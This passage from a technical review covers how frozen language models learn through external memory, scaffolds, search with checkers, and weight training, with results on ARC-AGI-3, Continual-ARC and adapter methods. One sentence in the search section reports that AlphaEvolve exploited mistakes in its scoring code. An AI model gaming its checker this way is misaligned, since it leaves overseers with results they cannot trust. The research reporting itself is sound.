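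The second version sends vectors instead of text between the two passes. A trained network called the Connector, with two transformer layers and 400 million weights, takes the vectors from the end of the first pass and feeds them into the first layer of the second pass. This version scored 26.0%.

The Connector alone might have caused the gain, so Levine and colleagues also tested it with a single pass. After 10,000 training steps, J1-Large scored 17.1 on the development set with a soft prompt, 18.6 with a Connector in front of a single pass, and 20.8 with two passes joined by a Connector. The second pass accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.7 points gained. The larger J1-Grande scored 22.1 with one pass, so running J1-Large twice closed about three quarters of the gap between the two models.

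The two versions differed most on questions that the model had got wrong in all 64 samples. The text version answered 3.8% of these correctly and the Connector version 12%. Text carries forward only the sampled answers, while the vectors probably preserve traces of others. In both versions, the second pass makes better use of what is already in the weights. The system stores nothing after it answers, so this work doesn't help it with the next question.

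### A frozen model as the processor of a computer

If the system can also store text between passes, repeated passes can in principle carry out any computation. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved this for Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an existing Google model, without changing its weights. The external memory is necessary because a deterministic model that reads inputs of limited length can receive only a finite number of different inputs. Without the memory, the model is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, which can't check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets is balanced.

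In the proof, the system simulates a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other computer if the tape contains the right program and data. Schuurmans used a very small one with two symbols, 0 and 1, and 15 states named A to O. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and switches to state B. If it reads a 1, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A.

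The external memory is a list of named entries. There is one entry for each position on the tape, one called *i* for the position of the head, and one for each state, containing a prompt that expresses the state's rules. An entry called *op* contains the prompt to run next. The scaffold repeats four steps:

1. Take the prompt from *op* and insert the symbol at position *i*.
2. Run the frozen model on this prompt, always choosing the most probable token, so that the same prompt always produces the same output.
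3. Find the assignments in the output by simple pattern matching and carry them out. They write a symbol at position *i*, raise or lower *i* by one, and copy the next state's prompt into *op*.
4. Stop if *op* contains the word "halt". Otherwise return to step 1.

Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is at position 42, which contains a 1. The prompt sets the result to "go to B, write 0, move right". It then states that if 1 equals 1, the result is "go to A, write 1, move right", and ends by asking for the result. The model has to output the second instruction. The scaffold then writes a 1 at position 42, changes *i* to 43 and leaves the prompt for A in *op*. Every prompt begins with worked examples of such conditions.

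Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model gave the right output each time. Because every step of the simulation uses one of these prompts, the 29 checks guarantee a correct simulation of any length, provided the memory is large enough.

Schuurmans kept the code outside the model very simple, so that the scaffold could not be universal without the model. But the model's part is simple too, and a table with 29 rows could replace its 540 billion weights. The system is universal because it combines a finite controller with unlimited memory. Some other models failed at even the model's small part, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable results with conditions of the form "if, then, else".

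A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), showed that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without a separate memory if its output can be arbitrarily long, because the text it has already written serves as the memory. Both results apply to existing models, whereas the earlier proof that prompting is Turing-complete used specially designed weights.

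### Running a program and finding one

Universality means that for every computable task, some memory content makes the system perform it. The theorem doesn't cover how that content gets into the memory. In Schuurmans's system, a person wrote the prompts for the 15 states, and somebody would also have to write the program on the tape. An ordinary laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory, but it doesn't learn bookkeeping by itself, so somebody has to install a program for it.

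Finding the right program is much harder than running it. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible programs of 200 bits, far too many to try. No method can determine for every program whether it does a given job, or even whether it will ever stop. Passing tests on examples doesn't prove that a program is correct either. A program that doubles every number and one that doubles numbers below 1,000 but outputs zero for the rest will both pass any doubling test that uses only numbers below 1,000.

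A search therefore needs feedback and a basis for choosing among programs that pass the same tests. A universal machine doesn't provide that basis, but a pretrained language model does, since its weights make code that resembles human code more probable. In the notation of the first section, universality concerns what M could contain, while learning depends on how well u finds something useful to put there.

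### Programs as memory

In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an early agent that stored working programs in memory. Voyager used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each task, and when the program failed, the scaffold returned the error messages for another attempt. Once GPT-4, in a separate call, judged the task complete, the system stored the program with a description so it could be retrieved for similar tasks. New programs could call old ones, so a program for making a pickaxe could use an earlier one for collecting wood.

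In a new Minecraft world, Voyager completed four new tasks in every run. A version without the library also completed most of them but needed more attempts. The tasks combined familiar steps in new ways, and the game's rules stayed the same, so conditions were close to ideal for a library of programs. Continual-ARC, covered in the next section, also compares a program library with other systems.

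*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies what happens when the rules do change. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with several levels each. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can take a few actions, but is not told what they do or how to win. The layout, objects and winning condition can change from one level to the next.

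Wu and colleagues' first agent kept its memory in prose and condensed 2,416 notes into 106. It once guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and relied on it from then on. A rule written as a script is easier to correct, because the agent can run the script on the recorded game and check whether its predictions match what happened. Later agents therefore wrote scripts as well as notes, and the scaffold logged every action and its result.

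The advantage is clearest in the game m0r0, where the horizontal controls reversed at level 5 and again at level 6. All three agents running Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5 and failed at first. Two then changed their scripts to take the direction as a parameter, so they had to supply it each time. At level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The third only edited the stored value and made the same mistake at level 6. All three agents recorded the direction for each level in their notes, but none recorded that they had to check it every time.

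These cases are persuasive evidence of how scripts help, but they don't show how much, because the prose agent was an earlier design and no two runs differed only in the form of their memory.

The agents also did not build a growing library of scripts like Voyager's. They wrote 2,319 scripts before a change of level and never reused 74% of them in any form. Scripts ran or imported other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of these cases involved a script from a different level. Most of the imported scripts contained fixed numbers from the level they were written for. One simulator set the board to 19 by 19 as soon as it loaded, so it was useless on the next board.

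The agents usually carried over the general rule and wrote it out again in a new script. For level 6 of one game, the agent kept five simulator functions that described the rules and replaced four that described the old layout and goal. The agents never removed mistakes from their notes. One file contained two contradictory models of the player, 65 lines apart. Neither was marked as wrong, so the agent had to go back to the log to find out which was right.

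The log may matter more than the scripts. Wu and colleagues took their design from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared coding agents with and without a complete log. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-3's public games without the log and 41.2% with it. With the log, it still scored 40.7% when the scaffold deleted all the agent's own files after every call.

But the agent needed code to use the log. It scored only 23.1% when it could open the log but not search it, 27.2% with a text search and 38.3% with Python. So keeping old programs hardly mattered for this model. It did better because it could write a new program whenever it needed something from the record. This fits Zhang, Lin and colleagues' finding that models often did better with raw records than with their own summaries.

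Fox and colleagues also let agents play NetHack, a long dungeon game, five times in a row while keeping the log. GPT-5.6's best score over the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, though the difference was small in the first game. Taking the best of five games raises both figures, but the growing gap suggests that the agent learned from earlier games. All five games used the same random seed, so the agent improved on a repeated task.

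### How far scaffolds raise ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of actions as well as on success. For a completed level, the score is

min((h / a)², 1.15)

where h is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed and a the number the agent needed. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets only 25%. Forgetting an earlier discovery is therefore expensive, since the agent has to spend further actions making it again.

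Three comparisons hold the model constant and change how much of the past it can use:

| Model | Less memory (%) | More memory (%) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Fox and colleagues) | 24.0 | 41.2 | public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 13.3 | 38.3 | public |
| GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize) | 62.7 | 98.6 | semi-private |

The second row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. The score nearly tripled, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

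According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, replied that its official scores use one standard setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That rule is reasonable for comparing models, but OpenAI's result shows that a low score in the standard setup can reflect lost information as much as the model's inability to learn the game.

Such gains may not extend to games that the scaffold's developers have never seen. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones, and ARC Prize doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress because developers can tune their systems to those games. When ARC Prize tried an early scaffold on public games that the scaffold's developers hadn't seen, the same model scored 97% on one game and 0% on another.

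The best evidence for a gain on unseen games is the last row of the table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other setup kept the model's internal reasoning between calls and used compaction, much like OpenAI's two settings. With the same maximum reasoning effort, the second setup scored 36 points higher on the semi-private games and cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Neither setting is specific to a particular game, which is probably why the gain carried over. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with this kind of setup.

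Comparisons that mix different games are much weaker. Strands Agents, whose software Wu and colleagues used, contrasts Claude Opus 5's score of 99.95% in its scaffold with an official score of 30.16%. Wu and colleagues measured the 99.95% on the public games, while ARC Prize takes its official scores from the semi-private ones. Similarly, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but its 41.2% with Fox and colleagues' log is from the public games. The two sets seem to differ in difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% officially and 13.3% on the public games with the same scaffold. That difference is too small to explain most of either gap, but a fair comparison would require testing both setups on the same games.

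Scaffolds built for this benchmark improve scores surprisingly little over keeping a complete log. WorldModeler, which has about 600 lines of instructions for building a simulator of each game, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5. Fox and colleagues' agent, which has about 30 lines of instructions, scored within four points of it at less than a fifth of the cost.

The benchmark's 2026 competition tested entries on hidden games, with limited hardware and no internet access. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics processor. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system trained no weights on the test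 games. Scaffolds with external memory can therefore work on unfamiliar games, but it is unclear how much the files contributed because there is no run of the same model without them.

In most of these tests, each game starts with an empty memory. The gains show that a system can learn a game while playing it and carry some of what it learned to later levels with different layouts, but not that playing one game makes it better at another.

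### Search with an outside checker

Levine and colleagues' model had to evaluate its own candidate answers, and generating more of them soon stopped helping. For some problems, ordinary software can check answers reliably, so a system can benefit from generating thousands or millions of them.

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, works this way. One problem it was applied to is finding the largest possible cap set. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 points.

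The researchers wrote a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The frozen model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. The scaffold ran each version, counted the points in the resulting set and saved the better versions. It then put some of these in the context and had the model write a new one. After many rounds, the search found a cap set with 512 points.

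Suppose the model writes a record-breaking program once in a million attempts and can't tell it from the failures. Picking out that program takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits of information, all of which comes from the checker. The model's weights also contribute, because they raise the odds to one in a million, while a program made of random characters would have almost no chance.

Feeding good attempts back into the context reduces the number of attempts needed to find a better result. Suppose a record requires two separate improvements, and the model finds each with probability 1 in 1,000 per attempt. Finding both in the same attempt would take about a million attempts on average. If the checker's score rises with the first improvement and the model can build on it, the search needs only about 2,000.

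AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system by Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the same method to whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Both the search and the knowledge in the weights contributed, since results got worse when every attempt started from the original program and when only a smaller model wrote the changes.

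The quality of the results depends on the checker. Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues found in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was very good at exploiting mistakes in the code that scored its answers. A correct checker can also be incomplete. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one task using a feedback signal. For the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which preceded ARC-AGI-3, a few solved examples provide this signal. Frieder's system wrote and tested programs for these puzzles and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. But a program can fit every example and still fail on the actual question, like the doubling program that works only for small numbers.

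Formal proofs have a much stricter checker, because software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The proof's correctness therefore doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A proof checker can also confirm intermediate results during a search, so that later attempts can build on them.

A checker can't show where an idea came from. If people suggested the method in the prompt, they supplied an important part of the information, and the search and the checker supplied the rest.

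None of this changes the frozen model's weights. After a search, the new program or proof is saved in a file, and the system can use it immediately by putting it in the context. Without the file, the model's chance of producing the same result would still be one in a million. A saved program can also give the search a better starting point on a related problem, but only if the scaffold retrieves it.

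Developers can also train a model on the results of a search. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next generation of models this way. Frieder's system records its agents' work in a form suitable for further training, and one of the ARC-AGI-3 entries switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning six hours into its nine-hour run. Such training can make a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, even with an empty memory, but the model is then no longer frozen.

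## External memory and weight training tested on the same tasks

Most tests of agents that keep notes don't train the weights, and most tests of continual training leave out external memory, so the two approaches are hard to compare. The Continual Learning Bench, for example, included only systems that carry text forward. Lenton and colleagues reviewed about 200 benchmarks and methods, found none that compared external memory with weight training on recurring tasks, and designed Continual-ARC to do so.

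### A stream of returning puzzles

The main experiments use ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest edition of the ARC puzzles. Each task has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for example by filling in every enclosed area. A few pairs of grids demonstrate the rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, so recalling facts from pretraining helps little.

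Michael Hodel's Re-ARC software can generate new grids for each of the 400 training tasks. Lenton and colleagues used it to build a stream of 200 puzzles from 25 tasks, each appearing eight times with a different grid each time. About four tasks are active at once. Each comes up a few times, then returns after a gap that is usually short but can be as long as 141 puzzles. New tasks keep appearing through the first half of the stream.

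Every puzzle has a label identifying its task, because the same grid can be a valid input for two different rules. The label makes retrieval easier than in most real work, since a system can store its experience by task label.

The system starts each puzzle in a new conversation with no demonstrations. It may request up to eight demonstrations, one at a time, and submit up to eight wrong answers. The only feedback on an answer is whether it is correct. After this feedback, the system may store anything, including notes, programs and changes to its weights.

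### The charge for feedback

Each demonstration and each wrong answer costs one point. With d demonstrations and w wrong answers, the charge for a puzzle is

c = d + w if the system solves it, and c = 16 if it doesn't

A system that requests three demonstrations, submits one wrong grid and then gets the answer right gets 4 penalty points, a quarter of the maximum. A system that fails gets 16, even if it never requested a demonstration.

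As in the Continual Learning Bench, the researchers ran every system a second time with its memory wiped before each puzzle. If U₀ is the average charge with the memory wiped and U the average charge with it intact, the share saved is

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

Suppose the system in the example loses 4 points every time its memory is wiped. If it keeps the three demonstrations, it loses no points for them when the task returns, but it may make the same wrong guess and lose 1 point. The share saved, S, is then (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75, although the system hasn't stored the rule. With the rule in memory, it would lose no points and S would be 1. A negative S means the system did worse with its memory than without it.

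During the stream itself, no memory can help with a task's first appearance. For the stream, Lenton and colleagues therefore divide the saving by the most that perfect memory could have saved:

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

Here U* is the average charge for a system that has the usual charge the first time and none afterwards. Over eight appearances, the total charge is 32 points for the wiped system in the example, 4 + 7 = 11 for the one that keeps its demonstrations, and 4 for perfect memory. L is therefore (32 − 11)/(32 − 4) = 21/28, or 0.75 again.

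At the end of the stream, the researchers stopped all learning and gave every system two 100-puzzle tests. One test had new grids for the 25 tasks in the stream, and the other had 100 tasks that weren't in the stream. A system can improve its score on the unseen tasks only by getting better at working out new rules.

### What notes, programs and training saved

Lenton and colleagues used two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They tried several ways of keeping experience:

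- A demonstration cache stores every demonstration the system has paid for and shows it again for free.
- A program library also has the model write a Python program for each task. It keeps the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it first when the task returns.
- Prime-agent, an existing harness, lets the model save notes, files and skills as it sees fit.
- Guided prime-agent adds written instructions to follow the program library's procedure.
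- Trained weights are a set of LoRA matrices added to Qwen, which learn during the stream to imitate GLM.

The table gives the share saved on each test.

| System | Qwen: returning | Qwen: unseen | GLM: returning | GLM: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Prime-agent | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Guided prime-agent | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
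| Guided prime-agent, notes by GLM | 0.34 | −0.05 | – | – |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

Qwen's own notes produced no measurable savings, even with guidance. The program library did much better on returning tasks but made no measurable difference on unseen ones, because a program that solves one puzzle doesn't solve another. Only training the weights produced clear savings on both tests, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.35 for the share saved on unseen tasks.

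With GLM, guidance made a large difference on returning tasks. On unseen tasks, the interval for its effect ran from −0.02 to 0.16, so it may not have helped. The figures for GLM without guidance come from one run of the stream. Over three runs and many more plays of the tests, GLM without guidance saved 0.25 on returning tasks and 0.08 on unseen ones. Both savings were measurable, so notes did help on unseen tasks, but only slightly.

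On returning tasks, Qwen also did better in absolute terms with the program library than after weight training, using 22% of its budget rather than 36%. ARC suits such a library unusually well because every rule can be written as a short program and tested on the demonstrations. Good judgement about contracts would be harder to store this way.

### Why the notes went unused

GLM wrote useful notes but usually didn't see them when they applied. By the end of the stream, it had saved 106 notes and described the rules for all 25 tasks. But prime-agent listed at most six notes at the start of a puzzle, and selected them before it knew which task was coming. GLM returned 154 times to a task for which it already had a note, and the list included that note only 40 times. On those 40 puzzles, it used 10.6% of its budget and solved them all. On the other 114, it used 23.7%, about the same as with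 its memory wiped.

Lenton and colleagues also tested three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, and each failed at a different step. In prime-agent, a note lasts beyond the current conversation only if the model marks it as global, which Luna never did in 600 conversations. Hermes-agent loaded its skill files reliably, but most of them contained general advice that didn't lower the charge. Openclaw moves a note into its permanent memory only after the agent has searched for it several times, and no note met that condition.

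With Luna at high reasoning effort, asking the harnesses to store anything useful after each puzzle raised the share prime-agent saved on returning tasks to 0.42, but openclaw's to only 0.07. Openclaw wrote dozens of notes but almost never opened them. When also told where to store each program and to look there first, all three harnesses saved between 0.62 and 0.72. The harnesses could store and retrieve what mattered, but neither Luna nor the default instructions made them do it.

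Qwen had a more basic problem with writing actions the software could read, and it gave up on about half to two thirds of the puzzles in the stream after failing to do so. To test whether better notes would help, the researchers gave Qwen the notes GLM had kept while playing the stream. Qwen saved 0.34 on returning tasks when both models had the guidance. In the last 50 puzzles, it opened the right program only 30 times and solved only 17 without a demonstration.

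In one version of this experiment, the researchers put all 71 of GLM's note files into Qwen's context for every puzzle, about 89,000 tokens in all, so retrieval could not fail. Qwen then saved 0.64 on returning tasks, about as much as with trained weights, but only 0.02 on unseen ones. Poor retrieval therefore doesn't explain why the notes failed on unseen tasks.

### Could a better library have helped with unseen tasks?

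Notes about one rule might help with another if they describe parts that both rules share. Re-ARC builds all 400 of its training rules from 160 small functions, which do things like move an object or select a group of cells. The unseen tasks use many of the same operations, so a system that discovered and stored these functions should have an advantage on those tasks.

Lenton and colleagues instructed GLM to build such a library. The library ended up with 75 functions, but 21 of GLM's 25 programs were a single call to a function that solved the whole task. Only one function served two programs. GLM followed the wording of the instruction but still kept one solution per task.

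The researchers then gave GLM the real functions behind the stream's rules, but this also produced no measurable savings. GLM used the functions in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles and otherwise wrote ordinary Python. It also had little to gain from them, because it already solved about 96% of the unseen tasks and most of the resources counted against it were demonstrations. A library can't replace demonstrations, because the system still has to find out what the new rule is. The result is therefore better evidence about GLM than about libraries. A weaker model that used the functions might benefit more.

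### What the trained weights learned

The training method, DAgger, dates from 2011. Qwen plays a puzzle, and GLM writes the reply it would have given at each of Qwen's turns. Training adjusts Qwen's added matrices to make GLM's replies more likely, and the updated Qwen plays later puzzles. Because the examples start from situations Qwen got into, they also show how to recover from its mistakes.

Some of Qwen's improvement came from learning to use the harness. Untrained, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen tasks in prime-agent but 31 in a plain loop with no tools. After training, it solved between 47 and 52 in prime-agent. Measured against the plain loop, training reduced the charge by about 17% on unseen tasks instead of 29%, and by about 46% on returning tasks instead of 57%. Giving the untrained model the written advice on how to play that GLM was given as the teacher raised its score only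 to between 22 and 33 solved tasks. Qwen therefore seems to have improved at the puzzles themselves, as well as at using the harness and following good advice.

That improvement came partly from GLM, which could already solve nearly all of these tasks. Training transferred some of GLM's ability to Qwen's weights. The training data, 21,047 replies totalling 21.3 million tokens, was far larger than the notes and 162 times Qwen's context window. The result shows that weights can store a general skill that GLM's files did not convey, but not that Qwen could have developed the skill by practising alone. In reinforcement learning without a teacher, progress stopped after a few early wins.

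More varied practice raised the share saved on unseen tasks further, to 0.40 with two separate streams and 50 tasks in all. Four streams and 100 tasks gave no further improvement (0.39), apparently because each round of training stopped too early. Training once more on everything collected from the four streams raised the share to 0.46.

Qwen showed no measurable forgetting. It did about as well on tasks it hadn't practised for a long time as on recent ones, probably because every round of training drew on all the earlier games. Training for one stream took 263 GPU-hours and cost about $1,250, including the teacher's replies but not the cost of running Qwen.

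Several features of the study limit how far these results can be generalised. Most of the experiments used fairly small models and the easiest of the benchmark's three tracks, and only Qwen had its weights trained. The researchers used 23 of the 100 unseen tasks to help choose the training settings, though leaving those out lowers the share saved only from 0.29 to 0.27. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills, including one for improving its notes, failed to load, but repeating parts of the experiment with them installed made no clear difference. Lenton and colleagues work for Unify, which builds its own agent systems, so they have a commercial interest in how other companies' harnesses perform. They have published their code and the records of every run, which makes the results easier to check.

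### When the context works better than training

In other experiments, putting information in the context seems to work better than training it into the weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using Gemini 1.5 Flash, and covered more than the reversed family relationships described earlier.

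One set of 100 statements compared nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tested whether the model could reverse the comparison. Another set contained pairs of statements that together implied a third. The largest set used 2,200 short documents to describe 110 categories of animals and objects, keeping their real relationships but giving them nonsense names.

Overall, the model did better with the statements in its context than after fine-tuning on them. The advantage was large for reversed descriptions of invented celebrities, smaller for the nonsense comparisons, and almost absent for categories about which the model had only one fact. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made the context much less effective, so the gap may depend on how natural the material is. The fine-tuned model still did better than chance on reversals in the animal documents,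 where other sentences pointed to the same conclusion.

A preliminary test had the model learn a procedure instead of facts. The researchers invented an operation on mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on taking a derivative, and gave the model solved examples either in context or through fine-tuning. With only a few examples, putting them in context worked better. Adding more hardly changed the in-context results, but the fine-tuning results kept improving.

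These findings are compatible with Continual-ARC because the two studies tested different things. Lampinen and colleagues put everything the model needed into its context, so it only had to draw a conclusion. The closest equivalent in Continual-ARC is the version with all of GLM's files in the context, where Qwen did about as well on returning tasks as it did after training. For an unseen task, no file contained the rule, so Qwen had to be better at finding rules. That is closer to the invented procedure, where fine-tuning benefited from more examples.

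The training data also differed. A model trained on plain statements has to work out their consequences during training, whereas GLM's replies included its reasoning. When Lampinen and colleagues added inferences to the training data, their fine-tuned model often did better than the one given the statements in context. Model size may also matter. On some questions, their smaller model, with eight billion weights, did worse with the statements in context than after ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen3.5-9B is about the same size.

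### Training a model to use its notes

Training can also improve how a model uses its notes, while the facts stay in text, if the model overlooks good notes or relies on outdated ones. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) tested this in three workspaces: a fictional law firm with about 100 million tokens of documents, data from a fictional office-supplies business, and Engram's internal documents.

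Claude models first wrote the notes, and GEPA optimized the prompt. Engram then trained the agent with GRPO, keeping the notes and prompt fixed. The agent ran on Qwen 3.8 27B in two of the workspaces and on GLM-5.3 Flash in the other. The reward had the form

reward = accuracy − λ × cost

where λ determines how much the agent loses for a long search. The agent could read the notes, the original documents or both. In one illustration, a new engineer asks which of two setup guides to follow. The agent reads a note saying that one of them is out of date, then opens the current guide for the details.

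Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points on test questions not used in training. The untrained agent had the same notes and the same prompt, so the gain came from the training. However, the test questions were related tasks in the same workspaces, not a new kind of work, so part of what the agent learned could be specific to one company's files.

Engram also kept changing the notes after training. After 23 million tokens of edits, the trained agent still did better than the untrained one, so it must have learned more than the notes' original wording. According to Engram, the training cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes.

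The company clearly stands to benefit from this result. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes the company's business as training models on customers' own information, and Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* says it was founded on the idea of putting a team's knowledge directly into the weights. Still, the experiment addresses a failure that independent researchers have also found. In several studies, agents ignored correct notes that were already in their context.

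*Mem-α* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write notes, which Engram's agent never did. The model learns what to store, how to organise it and when to update it. In the notation of the first section, Engram improved the model's use of M, and *Mem-α* improved u. Both methods change weights, but the facts can stay in a file that people can read and correct.

### Moving a lesson from the context into the weights

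Developers can also use the context to produce training data and then remove it, a method called context distillation. In the furniture-shop example, the model offered store credit with probability 0.95 when the refund rule was in its context and 0.10 when it wasn't. Training could adjust the weights until the model offered store credit as often without the rule as with it.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher has the question x and a demonstration c, which shows an expert's answer. The student has only the question. Training reduces the difference between their predictions:

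D = Σ p_student(y | x) · log [p_student(y | x) / p_teacher(y | x, c)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and D is zero when the student and teacher give each answer the same probability. Suppose store credit and cash are the only possible answers. At first the student gives store credit a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.95, so D is about 2.38. If training raises the student's probability to 0.90, D falls to about 0.02. In practice, the method compares the student and teacher token by token, and a version of the formula with their roles reversed worked best.

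*On-policy* means that the student writes the answers used in training, and the teacher only scores them. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the expert's text, which may be very different from what the model would write. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) points out that distillation usually needs a stronger teacher. Here the teacher is stronger because it has extra information in its context.

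Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on requests that each call for a particular software tool. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool in 42% of cases on its own and in 100% with a demonstration. The demonstration answered the same question, so the perfect score alone isn't surprising. More usefully, the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's predictions were also much closer to the original model's (a distance of 0.68) than a fine-tuned model's were (1.26), measured on the same kind of scale as D.

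A small distance should limit forgetting, and this is what happened in an experiment that trained one model to use tools, then answer chemistry questions, then answer medical questions. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next one began.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the explanation that training on the student's own answers protects it from forgetting. On programming problems, a similar method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did. When the model was fine-tuned directly on the teacher's successful answers, it learned much less and forgot more, even though those answers came from a version of the same model.

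Self-distillation doesn't always help. When Lenton and colleagues tried it in Continual-ARC, Qwen played worse than before. They had put GLM's move in the teacher's context, but Qwen often treated it as a move it had already made, and training reinforced this mistake.

In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes its own training examples from new information, fine-tunes on them and then takes a test. Reinforcement learning rewards the examples that lead to better test results. Zweiger and colleagues reported that the model still did gradually worse on earlier material as the updates accumulated.

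### Lessons stored as separate adapters

Self-Direction, from Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, keeps the original weights frozen and stores each lesson in its own LoRA adapter. When an agent fails a task, it goes through these steps:

1. The model reads the record of its attempt and works out what went wrong.
2. It turns the lesson into at most 24 short examples of an instruction and a good response.
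3. A training run of about a minute and a half fits a new adapter to the examples.
4. The agent tries again with the adapter attached. If it still fails, it removes the adapter and makes one last attempt.
5. The system saves the adapter with a description of the task. After a failure on a similar task, it can load this adapter instead of training a new one.

For Qwen3.6-27B, each adapter takes up about 85 megabytes. The collection of adapters is an external memory as defined in the first section, except that M contains weights instead of text.

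On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8%, which was 10.3 points higher than with the same reflections in the context. But Self-Direction allows up to three attempts, and giving the original model three attempts without any lessons raised its rate by 10.9 points. The lessons therefore account for roughly 6 of the 17 points gained.

The agent also has to find out that it has failed, and in these tests it learned this from the benchmark's own grading. Kansal and colleagues compare their results on command-line tasks with the official scores of much larger models, but those scores normally come from single attempts without such feedback, so the comparison makes Self-Direction look stronger than it is.

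To test whether lessons lasted, the researchers took 185 tasks the agent had failed and gave it each one three more times, with up to two attempts each time. With Self-Direction, the agent succeeded all three times on 18.9% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% with simple retrying. Of the tasks it solved the first time, it solved 67.3% again both later times, compared with 42.9% with simple retrying. Self-Direction helped, but the input was identical each time, and most of the failures remained.

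The evidence for transfer to other tasks is promising but limited. With 28 adapters trained on easy GAIA questions, the agent's success rate on 86 harder ones rose from 40.7% to 51.2%. A second attempt without an adapter raised it only to 43%. In another test, three adapters from one category of office tasks helped the agent solve 3 of the 6 tasks it had failed in a different category. That test had no comparison with a second attempt without adapters, and three tasks are too few to conclude much from.

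Training a new adapter can't overwrite an old one, and the agent always makes its first attempt with the original model. This prevents forgetting in the weights, but the system can still choose the wrong adapter. With a mismatched adapter, the agent performed worse than the original model. A single adapter for all the lessons would remove the need to choose, but it worked less well than separate ones.

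An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for. If a developer replaces that model, the collection of adapters becomes useless, but the new model can still use a file of written reflections.

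## The dispute over whether a frozen model with memory learns

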